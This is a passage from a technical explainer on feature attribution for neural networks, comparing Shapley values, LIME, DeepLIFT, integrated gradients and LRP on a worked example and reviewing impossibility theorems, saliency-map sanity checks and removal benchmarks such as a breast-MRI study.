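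The expected output given only some of the features is hard to estimate, so people often draw the absent features from the data independently of the present ones. The two versions can differ on which features the network uses. Suppose that f = x1, that x2 is always an exact copy of x1, and that both average 0. At (1, 1), knowing x2 also tells you x1, so the original definition gives attributions of (1/2, 1/2), although f ignores x2. Drawing the absent feature independently gives attributions of (1, 0), but it requires running the model on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions are guaranteed to agree only if the features are independent.

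Lundberg and Lee prove that Shapley values are the only scores with three properties. The scores account for the whole prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that adding the feature makes at least as much difference as before, whichever others are present. The third property, consistency, implies that the scores can depend only on the model's outputs with each feature either fully present or fully absent. Integrated gradients violates consistency because it also depends on the model's behavior when features are only partly present. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer Shapley values to integrated gradients only for someone who thinks that this behavior shouldn't count.

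Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and an image of 100 × 100 pixels has 10,000 features. Even a single randomly chosen order would need about 10,000 runs of the network, compared with a few hundred at most for integrated gradients. Implementations therefore estimate the values by sampling, and for images they usually treat groups of pixels as single features.

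### LIME and DeepLIFT

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input and uses the slopes as scores. Lundberg and Lee explain that for an image, LIME divides the picture into patches and replaces some of them with the average of nearby pixels. The fit gives more weight to copies closer to the original and penalizes complexity.

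The input (2, 1) to the small network has four possible copies. The network outputs 1 when both inputs are present, −4 with only x1, 1 with only x2, and 0 with neither. Suppose the fit has no penalty and gives a weight of 1 to the original, 1/2 to each copy with one input removed, and 1/4 to the copy with both removed. The slopes are then −4/3 for x1 and 11/3 for x2. The fitted line predicts 5/9 at (2, 1) instead of 1, so these scores don't account for the whole prediction.

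Lundberg and Lee found a set of weights that fixes this. If k of the M features are present, a copy gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, k)·k·(M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The weight is infinite when all or none of the features are present, which forces the fit to match the network at those two points. The slopes are then exactly the Shapley values, (−2, 3) in the small network. This method is called Kernel SHAP, and in practice it estimates the slopes from a sample of the copies.

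DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and the baseline, then makes one backward pass. In its basic version, it replaces the derivative of each ReLU with the change in the ReLU's output divided by the change in its weighted sum. For h1, the weighted sum goes from −1 at the baseline to 2 at the input and the output goes from 0 to 2, so the ratio is 2/3. The ratios for h2 and h3 are 1 and 0. Multiplying the backward pass's result for each input by the change in that input gives the attributions (−10/3, 13/3), the same as integrated gradients.

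DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree exactly in this example because, in a network with one hidden layer, each weighted sum changes at a constant rate along the straight line, so DeepLIFT's ratio equals the ReLU's average derivative. In deeper networks the two methods generally give different scores, but Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximated integrated gradients well in most of their tests. However, DeepLIFT can give the same feature different scores in two networks that compute the same function.

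### The answers side by side

Here are the scores for the small network at (2, 1) from every method that applies to it. Methods that need a baseline use (0, 0). Activation maximization doesn't apply because it doesn't score a given input, nor does Grad-CAM, which needs feature maps.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 | 5 | How fast does f change if this feature changes slightly? |
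| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | −0.68 | 4.36 | How fast does f change on average around this input? |
| Gradient × input | −2 | 5 | What would this feature add if the slopes at this input held everywhere? |
| Deconvnet | 1 | 3 | How strongly does this feature feed the units that raise f, active or not? |
| Guided backpropagation | 2 | 2 | How strongly does this feature feed the active units that raise f? |
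| LRP, proportional | −2 | 5 | What is this feature's share if each unit divides its relevance in proportion to contributions? |
| LRP, α = 1, β = 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | What is its share if only positive contributions count? |
| LRP, α = 2, β = 1 | 2/3 | 7/3 | What is its share if positive contributions get twice the weight of negative ones? |
| Removal | 0 | 5 | How much does f fall if this feature alone goes to 0? |
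| LIME, with the weights above | −4/3 | 11/3 | What is this feature's slope in the best linear fit to the altered copies? |
| Integrated gradients | −10/3 | 13/3 | How much of the change from the baseline comes from this feature if all features move together? |
| DeepLIFT | −10/3 | 13/3 | The same, estimated in one backward pass |
| Shapley values | −2 | 3 | How much does adding this feature change f, averaged over all orders? |

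Most of the methods rank x2 above x1, but they disagree about whether x1 lowered the score, raised it or made no difference. Removal gives x1 a value of 0 and Shapley values give it −2, and both are correct. Removing x1 when x2 is 1 doesn't change the score, but adding x1 when x2 is 0 lowers it by 4.

Much of this disagreement would disappear in a linear model. Removal, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values would all give each feature its weight times its difference from the baseline.

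### The choice of baseline

The results also depend on the baseline. These are the scores for the same input and the same network from three different baselines:

| Baseline | f at baseline | Removal | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 5) | (−10/3, 13/3) | (−2, 3) |
| (1, 1) | 2 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (0, 2) | 4 | (0, −5) | (2/3, −11/3) | (1, −4) |

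With (1, 1) as the baseline, x2 gets an attribution of zero because it already has its baseline value. With (0, 2) as the baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values reverse the sign of both features' attributions. Each row is correct for its own baseline, since the score at (2, 1) is higher than at (0, 0) but lower than at (1, 1) and (0, 2).

SHAP averages over several baselines, which combines these answers. If (0, 0) and (0, 2) are equally likely, the average Shapley values are (−1/2, −1/2). These averages don't show that x2 gets 3 with one baseline and −4 with the other.

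Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero and no signal of its own. For images they suggest a black picture, although they note that random noise would also qualify. A score near zero isn't enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, and the attributions could then reflect the peculiarities of that baseline. Like gradient × input, a black baseline has the drawback that black pixels always get an attribution of zero.

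### An impossibility result

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show that it is unsafe to conclude that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output, or that changing a feature with a score of zero would make no difference. People naturally draw these conclusions because completeness seems to make scores easy to interpret. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes completeness as grounding the meaning of a score's size and sign. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

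The baseline table contains counterexamples. With the baseline (0, 2), integrated gradients gives x1 a positive score, but a small increase in x1 lowers f. With the baseline (1, 1), x2 gets a score of zero, but a small change in x2 changes f by five times as much.

Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if, for any model, input and baseline distribution, its scores sum to the model's output minus the average output over the baselines. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does the version of SHAP that draws absent features independently.

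Bilodeau and colleagues treat the interpretation of a score as a hypothesis test. A user wants to know how the output changes as feature j varies within δ of its current value. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises with the feature, and the alternative that it falls. The user chooses between them by applying a rule, possibly randomized, to the attribution scores alone.

The rule's specificity here is its lowest probability of accepting the null hypothesis among all the models for which that hypothesis is true. Its sensitivity is its lowest probability of choosing the alternative among all the models for which the alternative is true. A coin flip has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5, while always choosing the alternative gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. The two add up to 1 for any rule that ignores the scores.

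The theorem states that for any complete and linear method, and any rule based on its scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule can be guaranteed to do better than guessing. This requires two conditions. Some of the baseline distribution must lie outside the interval being asked about, and the set of possible models must be rich enough to include functions with any chosen behaviour inside the interval and straight lines outside it. Sufficiently large ReLU networks meet the second condition when the behaviour in question is itself piecewise linear.

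### How the proof works

The proof builds models that depend only on feature j. By linearity, the feature gets the same score as it would in a model with one input. By completeness, that score is the output at x minus the average output over the baselines. Changing the function further from x can therefore give the feature any chosen score, whatever the function does near x.

Take a model with one input at x = 2, a baseline of 0, and a question about the interval from 1.5 to 2.5. Here are three possible functions:

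| Model | f(x) below 1.5 | f(x) from 1.5 upwards | Behaviour near 2 | Score of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 − x/3 | x | Rises | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| B | 2 + x/3 | 4 − x | Falls | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| C | −3 + 10x/3 | 2 | Flat | 2 − (−3) = 5 |

Models A and B have the same score, so any rule returns "falls" with the same probability p for both. The rule is correct for B with probability p and for A with probability 1 − p. The sensitivity can't exceed p and the specificity can't exceed 1 − p, so their sum can't exceed 1. Model C has a large score even though small changes to its input have no effect.

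Removal isn't complete in general, but for these one-input models its score also equals f(x) − f(0), so the same example rules out a guarantee for removal too.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. Algorithmic recourse means telling people what to change to get a different decision, such as whether raising or lowering some figure would help a loan application. Identifying a spurious feature means checking whether the output responds to something irrelevant to the task, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Both tasks require a test that distinguishes between model behaviours, but the proof can build models that differ in those behaviours and have identical scores.

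Attribution methods can be both complete and linear, but the theorem shows that these properties don't guarantee that the scores reveal how the model behaves near an input. Other papers sometimes describe the theorem inaccurately. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarize it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

### How much does the worst case matter?

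A specificity or sensitivity calculated over every possible model can be low because of a few strange functions that training would never produce. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a person reading SHAP values will be wrong half the time. Someone who knows more about the network, for example that it is nearly linear, can rule out many of the strange functions and may do much better.

Bilodeau and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that the problem also affects ordinary functions. The first is a calculation for the simple functions a·xⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. Under certain conditions on the baselines, a complete and linear score differs in sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time.

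For instance, let a = 1 and n = 2, so that f = x² − x, and let the baselines 0.8 and −0.8 be equally likely. The slope at x = 1 is 1, so raising x raises the output. But the output at x = 1 is 0 and its average over the baselines is 0.64, so x gets a score of −0.64. With these baselines and n = 2, the slope and the score have opposite signs for about 31% of the values of a.

The second kind of evidence comes from networks trained on five standard tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, protein location and abalone age) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, ten networks were trained from different random seeds, and attributions were computed for 20 test examples. The tests covered each non-categorical column in the tables and a sample of ten pixels in the images.

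To find the correct answers, they set one feature to 20 values within 10% of its range on either side of its original value and recorded the outputs. For recourse, they checked whether the average output was higher when the feature was above its original value or below it. For spurious features, they checked whether the output varied more than it did for 80% of a comparison set of examples. They then tried to predict these answers from the scores at 40 different thresholds, using the score's sign and size for recourse and only its size for spurious features.

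SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated gradients generally did worse when the baseline set every feature to its average than when it set every feature to its minimum. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but on images they too did about as well as guessing.

The results on tabular data are good evidence against using SHAP or integrated gradients for these two tasks. The image results are harder to interpret. Images have so many pixels that the researchers had to approximate SHAP by blocking out groups of them, although the test concerned single pixels. They also used only 20 steps for integrated gradients, the bottom of the recommended range.

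The gradient's poor performance is also surprising, because it should predict the effect of a small enough change. They report similar results for changes as small as 1% of a feature's range, but below that, rounding errors sometimes left the outputs unchanged. Rounding may have affected some of the image results as well. They suggest that networks trained on tables can be simple enough for the gradient to describe them over a wider range.

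### Small changes and direct queries

Bilodeau and colleagues argue that the gradient is better than complete and linear methods at deciding whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in a feature. For any particular model with a derivative at x, the gradient gives the right answer within some distance of x. Complete and linear scores can be wrong however small the distance, because they also depend on the model's behaviour at the baseline.

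The advantage is limited because that distance depends on the model. A network can be flat at x and start to rise just beyond it, so for any distance chosen in advance, some network has a gradient of zero at x but still responds within that distance. The proof finds a suitable distance for each function separately, not one that works for every function in a rich class.

They recommend a more direct approach, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and query the model. To check whether the output responds to a feature, for instance, a person can try random values of the feature and see whether the output changes. Suppose that the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature, and that the user wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues show that a test with n queries can have perfect specificity and a sensitivity of

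1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a sensitivity of about 92%. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a similar guarantee takes roughly 20,000 queries.

A more specific question can take much less computation to answer. To find out whether erasing the watermark would change the diagnosis, one can run the network on the X-ray with the watermark and without it. Removal was designed to answer this kind of question. The result wouldn't show what a partly faded watermark would do, and it still depends on what replaces the watermark's pixels.

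### Correlated features and retrained networks

Even a perfect attribution for one network may not apply to another network trained on the same data. Suppose two features, x1 and x2, are equal in every row of the data. The functions 2·x1, 2·x2 and x1 + x2 then make identical predictions on the data, but the first depends only on x1, the second only on x2, and the third on both. The random seed may determine which one the network learns.

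Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint released in May, turn this observation into an impossibility theorem. It concerns rankings of features by their overall importance to a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values, rather than scores for one prediction. They define three properties. A ranking is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model gives the first more importance, stable if it stays the same for every retrained model, and complete if it ranks every pair of features. (This is unrelated to completeness in the sense of scores that add up.)

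If two retrained models put the same pair of features in opposite orders, no ranking can have all three properties. The ranking has to place one of the features first, which makes it unfaithful to one of the models. The four-line proof doesn't depend on correlation, but correlation makes training likely to produce models that order the features differently.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show how often such disagreements occur. In the preprint's survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings. The preprint also derives a formula for boosted decision trees, which predicts that when two features have a correlation of 0.9, the dominant one will get 5.26 times the importance of the other. The measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on the depth of the trees. The preprint has no such formula for neural networks. A proof-checking program verified the theorems, but this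 only confirms that they follow from their assumptions, not that real training satisfies those assumptions. The preprint also wrongly describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist.

Caraker and colleagues propose training about 25 models and averaging their SHAP values, and they report that this brings the rate of reversed rankings below 1%. Features that are interchangeable in the data are then tied. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it can show income and debt as tied even when a lender's own network relies almost entirely on income.

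## How can anyone tell whether an attribution is right?

Nobody knows in advance which pixels a trained network relies on, so there is usually no correct map to compare an attribution with. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness, which is agreement between an attribution and what the model does, from plausibility, which is agreement with what a person expects. Judging a map by whether it makes sense confuses the two. If a network diagnoses pneumonia from a hospital's watermark on the X-ray, a faithful map highlights the watermark and looks wrong. An unfaithful map that highlights the lungs is more plausible, but it hides the network's reliance on the watermark.

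A saliency map's appearance can be misleading. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The edge detector uses no network or training data, yet its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Someone who expects a network to rely on the bird in a photo will take the bird's outline in the map as confirmation.

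A tiny network shows why edges can appear even in plain gradient maps. It slides one 3×3 filter across a greyscale image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient for a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units. In an even area of the image, the pattern of active units is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, the pattern changes and so does the gradient, even if the filter is random.

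### Randomizing the network

Adebayo and colleagues proposed two tests. In the first, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and recomputed the saliency map for the same image. A map that stays the same can't explain what the network learned. In one version, they started at the output layer and randomized each earlier layer in turn until the whole network was random. In another, they randomized one layer at a time and left the others trained. They tested Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomized in 17 stages, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

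They compared the maps mainly by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order, −1 if the order is reversed and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and is 1 if they are identical.

Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, no matter how much of the network was random, which fits the theory that they mostly recover the input image. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also hardly changed.

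In the integrated gradients and gradient × input maps, the bird from one photograph was still recognizable after several stages. The rank correlation stayed high for the scores' absolute values but fell to about zero almost immediately for the signed scores.

This can happen in the small network. Suppose randomizing the output weights changes them from (2, −3, 1) to (−1, 2, 2). At the input (2, 1), gradient × input then changes from (−2, 5) to (2, −3), which reverses the order of the two inputs. But the absolute values change from (2, 5) to (2, 3), so x2 still ranks first. In a photograph, multiplying almost any gradient by the pixel values produces a map that resembles the image, most clearly when the background is zero.

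For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it was more than 95% accurate on the shuffled data. This network had memorized its training images and could only guess on new ones. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. The guided maps also changed but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated gradients and gradient × input changed sign in places but kept the digit's shape, so someone could easily mistake these maps for real explanations.

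The paper concludes that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass and that guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM fail, but the result for Grad-CAM is less clear. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM similarity was about as high as guided backpropagation's, so by that measure Grad-CAM's maps hardly changed.

### Objections to the randomization tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task can decide the result when a trained network's saliency map is compared with a random network's. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so the random network's map may highlight the digit. A correct map for the trained network would highlight it too, and the two maps would then be similar even if the method worked perfectly.

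They designed tasks in which the correct map should look different from a random network's map:

- One network learned to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half erased.
- Two networks saw the same kind of image, a digit that might have a rectangle or a circle added. One learned to name the digit and the other to name the addition.
- Another network saw pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and learned to classify only the one from a chosen group of classes.

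Guided backpropagation now passed, as did the gradient. For the paired photographs of an espresso and a baboon, both methods highlighted only the espresso in the trained network, but they highlighted both photographs in a random network and in the network before it was trained on the pairs.

This shows that guided maps can reflect what a network has learned, but it doesn't address the more specific complaint that they ignore the upper layers and the chosen class. A network that never needs to recognize baboons may filter them out in its early layers, and a guided map could show this and still be the same for every class. The evidence also consists mostly of example images. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that, on suitable tasks, the test may be so easy that it doesn't distinguish one method from another.

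Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a conflict between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and LRP do badly on tests that randomize the network. But both did much better than the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring regions of ImageNet photographs and measured how far the prediction fell.

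They found that noise can produce a good score in the randomization test. SSIM multiplies two terms, one of which is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives about 0.50, and a covariance of 0 gives about 0.005. A method that drew fresh random noise each time would therefore seem extremely sensitive to the network's weights. Gradient maps are noisy, which may be part of the reason they do so well.

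The second problem is that randomizing the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers' output doesn't depend on a patch of grass, no choice of upper weights can make the network's output depend on it, and a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomization. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. In ResNet-34, one such network, the class scores before and after randomizing a layer were clearly correlated, so the explanation should have stayed partly the same.

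Large activations also tend to remain influential under random weights. A theorem in the paper applies to two groups with the same number of units, where every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. If the first group's random weights give it a positive total, the second group's total exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. Regions that strongly activate the lower layers will therefore usually stay bright.

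Binder and colleagues recommend using randomization only to test whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank methods that do respond, which seems right. Several of them had helped develop LRP, so they had a stake, but their argument about noise doesn't depend on whether LRP is good. Their blurring experiment is weaker support for guided backpropagation, because most ImageNet photographs contain one main object, and a map that marked this object for every class would do well.

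Sundararajan and Taly, replying to Adebayo and colleagues, found that integrated gradients passes the randomization test if the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions.

### Later randomization experiments

Several researchers who have since used the test found that the similarity measure affects the result as much as the attribution method does. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every method that left the gradient computation unmodified produced different maps when the weights were randomized, which agrees with the 2018 results.

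*qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests the built-in explanation map of a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and combines information across them. After the weights were fully randomized, the top 10% of patches in the old and new maps overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would give. The maps' cosine similarity was still 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps with no negative values, because any two of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, the maps (5, 6, 5, 6) and (6, 5, 6, 5) have a similarity of 0.98 although they rank the patches in opposite ways.

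Two similar maps can also come from different calculations. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats a backward pass as a random journey from the output to the inputs, with a probability for each route. Randomizing the weights changes these probabilities even when the maps stay similar, because a map adds up all the routes that end at the same pixel.

*GeoXplain* (2026) ran the test on Aurora, a weather-forecasting network. The maps from every method had collapsed by the time the whole network was random, and those from integrated gradients had become almost constant. A random network may barely respond to its input, and most methods would then produce a flat map, so this last stage is probably a poor way to tell good methods from bad ones. The paper treats passing the test as necessary for a trustworthy attribution, but not as proof that the attribution is scientifically valid.

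### Removing the highlighted pixels

Another approach is to check whether the pixels a map ranks highly have a large effect on the score. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed a test of this kind, often called pixel flipping. It replaces the highest-ranked region of the image, then the next highest, and so on, recording the class score after every step. If the map ranks the regions well, the score should fall quickly. The result for one image is the average fall:

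(1/(L + 1)) · Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L

where x⁽⁰⁾ is the original image, x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements and L is the number of replacements.

In the small network at (2, 1), suppose we remove an input by setting it to 0. Removing x2 first takes f from 1 to −4 and then to 0, so the average fall is (0 + 5 + 1)/3 = 2. Removing x1 first leaves f at 1 before it drops to 0, so the average fall is (0 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/3. A map that ranks x2 first therefore scores better on this test.

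The test uses only the order of the scores. Eleven of the 13 methods compared on the small network rank x2 first, so all eleven get the same result, even though their attributions differ on whether x1 raised the score, lowered it or made no difference. Positive-only LRP does worse because it ranks x1 first, and guided backpropagation doesn't rank them.

Samek and colleagues tested 5,040 images from each of three photograph collections. They replaced 100 squares of 9×9 pixels per image, about 16% of its area, with random colours, and repeated this ten times. LRP did best on all three collections, followed by the deconvnet and then gradient saliency, which did worse than a random ordering of the squares on one collection, SUN397.

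They suggest that this happened because the classifier had been trained on a different collection of scenes, and a gradient can be unreliable for unfamiliar images. They also point out that the gradient describes the effect of one specific small change, while the test makes large, arbitrary ones. So the experiment shows that gradients are bad at predicting the effect of such replacements, which they were never meant to do. The same research group developed LRP, although it did not tune LRP's existing settings for the test.

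### What replaces a removed feature

The results of removal tests depend on the value that replaces the removed input, just as removal scores depend on the baseline. In the small network, replacing an input with 0 changes f only if that input is x2 (from 1 to −4). Replacing an input with 1 changes f only if that input is x1 (from 1 to 2).

The choice of replacement values can also change which ranking scores better. If x1 is replaced with 0 and x2 with 2, removing x1 first leaves f at 1, and then removing x2 raises it to 4. Removing x2 first raises f from 1 to 6, and then removing x1 lowers it to 4. Lower scores count as better in this test, so the map that ranks x1 first now does better.

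A further problem with images is that a photograph with squares of random colour is unlike anything in the training data. The class score may fall because the image is unfamiliar, whether or not the replaced squares contained evidence for the class.

One way to check an attribution is to remove the pixels it ranks highest, train a new network on the altered images and measure its accuracy. If accuracy hardly falls, the attribution has missed pixels that are useful for the task. Hooker and colleagues used this test in a benchmark called ROAR (remove and retrain). *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) reports that several attribution methods did about as well in this benchmark as random rankings.

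After retraining, the altered inputs are no longer unlike the training data, but the new network may rely on different features. Suppose x2 is always a copy of x1 and the original network computes 2·x1. Removing x1 ruins that network's predictions, but a new network can use x2 and be just as accurate. Under ROAR, x1 would then appear unimportant, although the original network used only x1. The retraining test by Shah and colleagues has the same limitation.

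ROAD, a later benchmark, is instead designed to keep the altered images close to those the network was trained on. This makes a fall in the score easier to interpret, but realistic replacements can restore the information the test is supposed to remove. If most of a zebra's stripes remain, a good estimate of the missing patch will include stripes, so the score may barely fall even if the network relies on them.

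A common variant measures both deletion and insertion. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance and averages the class probability over the steps, so a lower average indicates a better attribution. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a higher average is better.

In *Learn to Rank*, Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026) train a second network to produce maps that do well on both deletion and insertion. Because the network is trained on these measures, it can learn to exploit their flaws. For example, removing a few scattered pixels might disrupt the classifier even if they aren't the evidence it normally uses. Schinagl and colleagues reduce such shortcuts by removing whole regions during training and varying the size of the grid. Still, good results on deletion and insertion are weaker evidence for these maps than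 for maps from a method that was not trained on them.

### The breast-MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues show how much these choices matter in practice. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast scans as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one, then tested seven ways of making saliency maps on 116 scans. They removed patches in four ways:

- setting them to a black far darker than anything in the scans
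- setting them to a white far brighter than anything in the scans
- setting them to the darkest value in the same scan
- attention masking, which cuts the patch out of the network's computation entirely

Here are the deletion results for three of the methods and a random ranking. Lower scores are better. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients. Gradient attention rollout tracks how information moves between patches from layer to layer.

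| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the methods are almost indistinguishable from random, and HiResCAM looks slightly worse than random. With attention masking, all three are clearly better. Poolpol and colleagues think that extreme values produce such unusual images that the network's confidence falls wherever the patches are.

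They also stress that Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout swap ranks depending on the replacement, but the differences between the two are small and their confidence intervals overlap. The table gives stronger evidence that the difference from random almost disappears.

The study also found that the rankings depend partly on whether a method explains a specific class. Some transformer methods produce one map for the whole prediction, while Grad-CAM makes a separate map for each class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the classes, its deletion result with attention masking went from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random, so much of its advantage came from having the class specified.

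The study covers one network and one task, and the network was right on only 57% of the test scans. A map can still be faithful to an inaccurate network, as the researchers point out, but the methods might rank differently on a more accurate one.

Even similar removal tests on the same network can disagree. Zimmermann and Loho report two on VGG16, called selectivity and pixel flipping:

| Ranking | Selectivity (lower is better) | Pixel flipping, first 5 steps (higher is better) |
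|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.570 | 0.203 |
| Integrated gradients | 4.838 | 0.262 |
| Occlusion | 5.214 | 0.130 |

Integrated gradients does worse than random on one measure and better on the other. Occlusion does worse than random on both, which is surprising because it scores features by removing them. One possible reason is that occlusion covers one patch at a time while the tests remove more and more of the image, but differences in patch size or in what replaces the removed pixels could also be responsible.

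### Planted features and object outlines

A more direct test uses a network whose important features are already known. Yona and Greenfeld's pairs of photographs are an example, since the network can be accurate only by using the photograph that determines the label. Another is BlockMNIST, where gradients highlighted an uninformative block. These tests can show clearly that a method has failed, but passing them is weaker evidence that it works elsewhere, because the designers choose tasks with one obvious source of evidence, while an ordinary photograph may contain dozens that overlap.

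People also use the outline of the object as the correct answer. One such measure, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the outline, where K is the number of pixels the outline contains. If a lesion covers 700 pixels and 350 of the 700 highest-ranked pixels are on it, the score is 50%.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) used this measure to test whether larger networks give better maps. It compared 11 networks, with 7 million to 303 million parameters, on two sets of chest X-rays and one of pet photographs. The maps came from five methods, including gradient saliency, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. The paper also introduced a second measure, which checks whether positive scores fall inside the outline and negative ones outside it.

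In most comparisons, smaller or shallower networks localized as well as larger or deeper ones, or better. Starting from weights already trained on other images usually improved accuracy but didn't consistently improve localization. Some networks predicted well even though almost none of the attribution fell inside the outline.

That last result has at least two possible explanations. The networks may have relied on something outside the marked area, such as a feature of the scanner, or the attribution methods may have failed to show what the networks used. Comparing the maps with an outline can't show which explanation is right. Scores also depend on the size of the marked area. A random map would score close to zero in one of the X-ray collections, where the marked area covers on average only 1.4% of the image, but about 30% in the pet photographs.

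Overlap with the object is a test of plausibility. A program that traced the object perfectly without running the network would get a perfect score for every network, including a random one. A faithful map could score poorly because the network used the background or only part of the object. In an example from Samek and colleagues, highlighting the whole of a handwritten 3 doesn't explain why the network classified it as a 3 rather than an 8, because part of the evidence is the empty space on the left, where an 8 would have ink. The second measure of Cedro and Chlebus has a related weakness, since it penalizes negative scores inside the object even when part of the object did count against the class.

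### Small changes to the input

Changes to an image that are too small to see and hardly affect the prediction often alter the explanation, although people expect it to stay about the same. Adebayo and colleagues describe work by Ghorbani and colleagues showing that an attacker can manipulate saliency maps. Poolpol and colleagues cite similar work by Dombrowski and colleagues, in which imperceptible changes to the input altered the map.

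The small network shows how a map can change abruptly. The inputs (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) are almost identical, and their scores are 1.99 and 2.03. But they lie on opposite sides of the line where h2 switches off and h3 switches on. With a baseline of (0, 0), the attributions are:

| Method | At (1.01, 1) | At (1, 1.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−1, 5) | (1, 3) |
| Integrated gradients | (−2.01, 4.00) | (0.00, 2.03) |
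| Shapley values | (−1.01, 3.00) | (−1.00, 3.03) |

The gradient for x1 changes sign. Integrated gradients also jumps, because the straight line from the baseline to each input lies entirely on that input's side of the switch. The Shapley values barely change, because they combine the network's outputs at a few inputs, and those outputs change only slightly. This stability is not evidence that Shapley values measure the right thing.

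The gradient is correct here too. The slope of f differs on the two sides of the line, and a map that hid this would describe the slope less accurately. An unstable map can therefore describe an unstable network faithfully. It is still a poor basis for a decision, because a tiny amount of camera noise could reverse what the map seems to show. One defence, which *Playing the Network Backward* credits to Dombrowski and colleagues, replaces the ReLU with softplus, log(1 + eᶻ), a curve whose slope changes gradually. The gradient then also changes gradually, but it is the gradient of a slightly different network.

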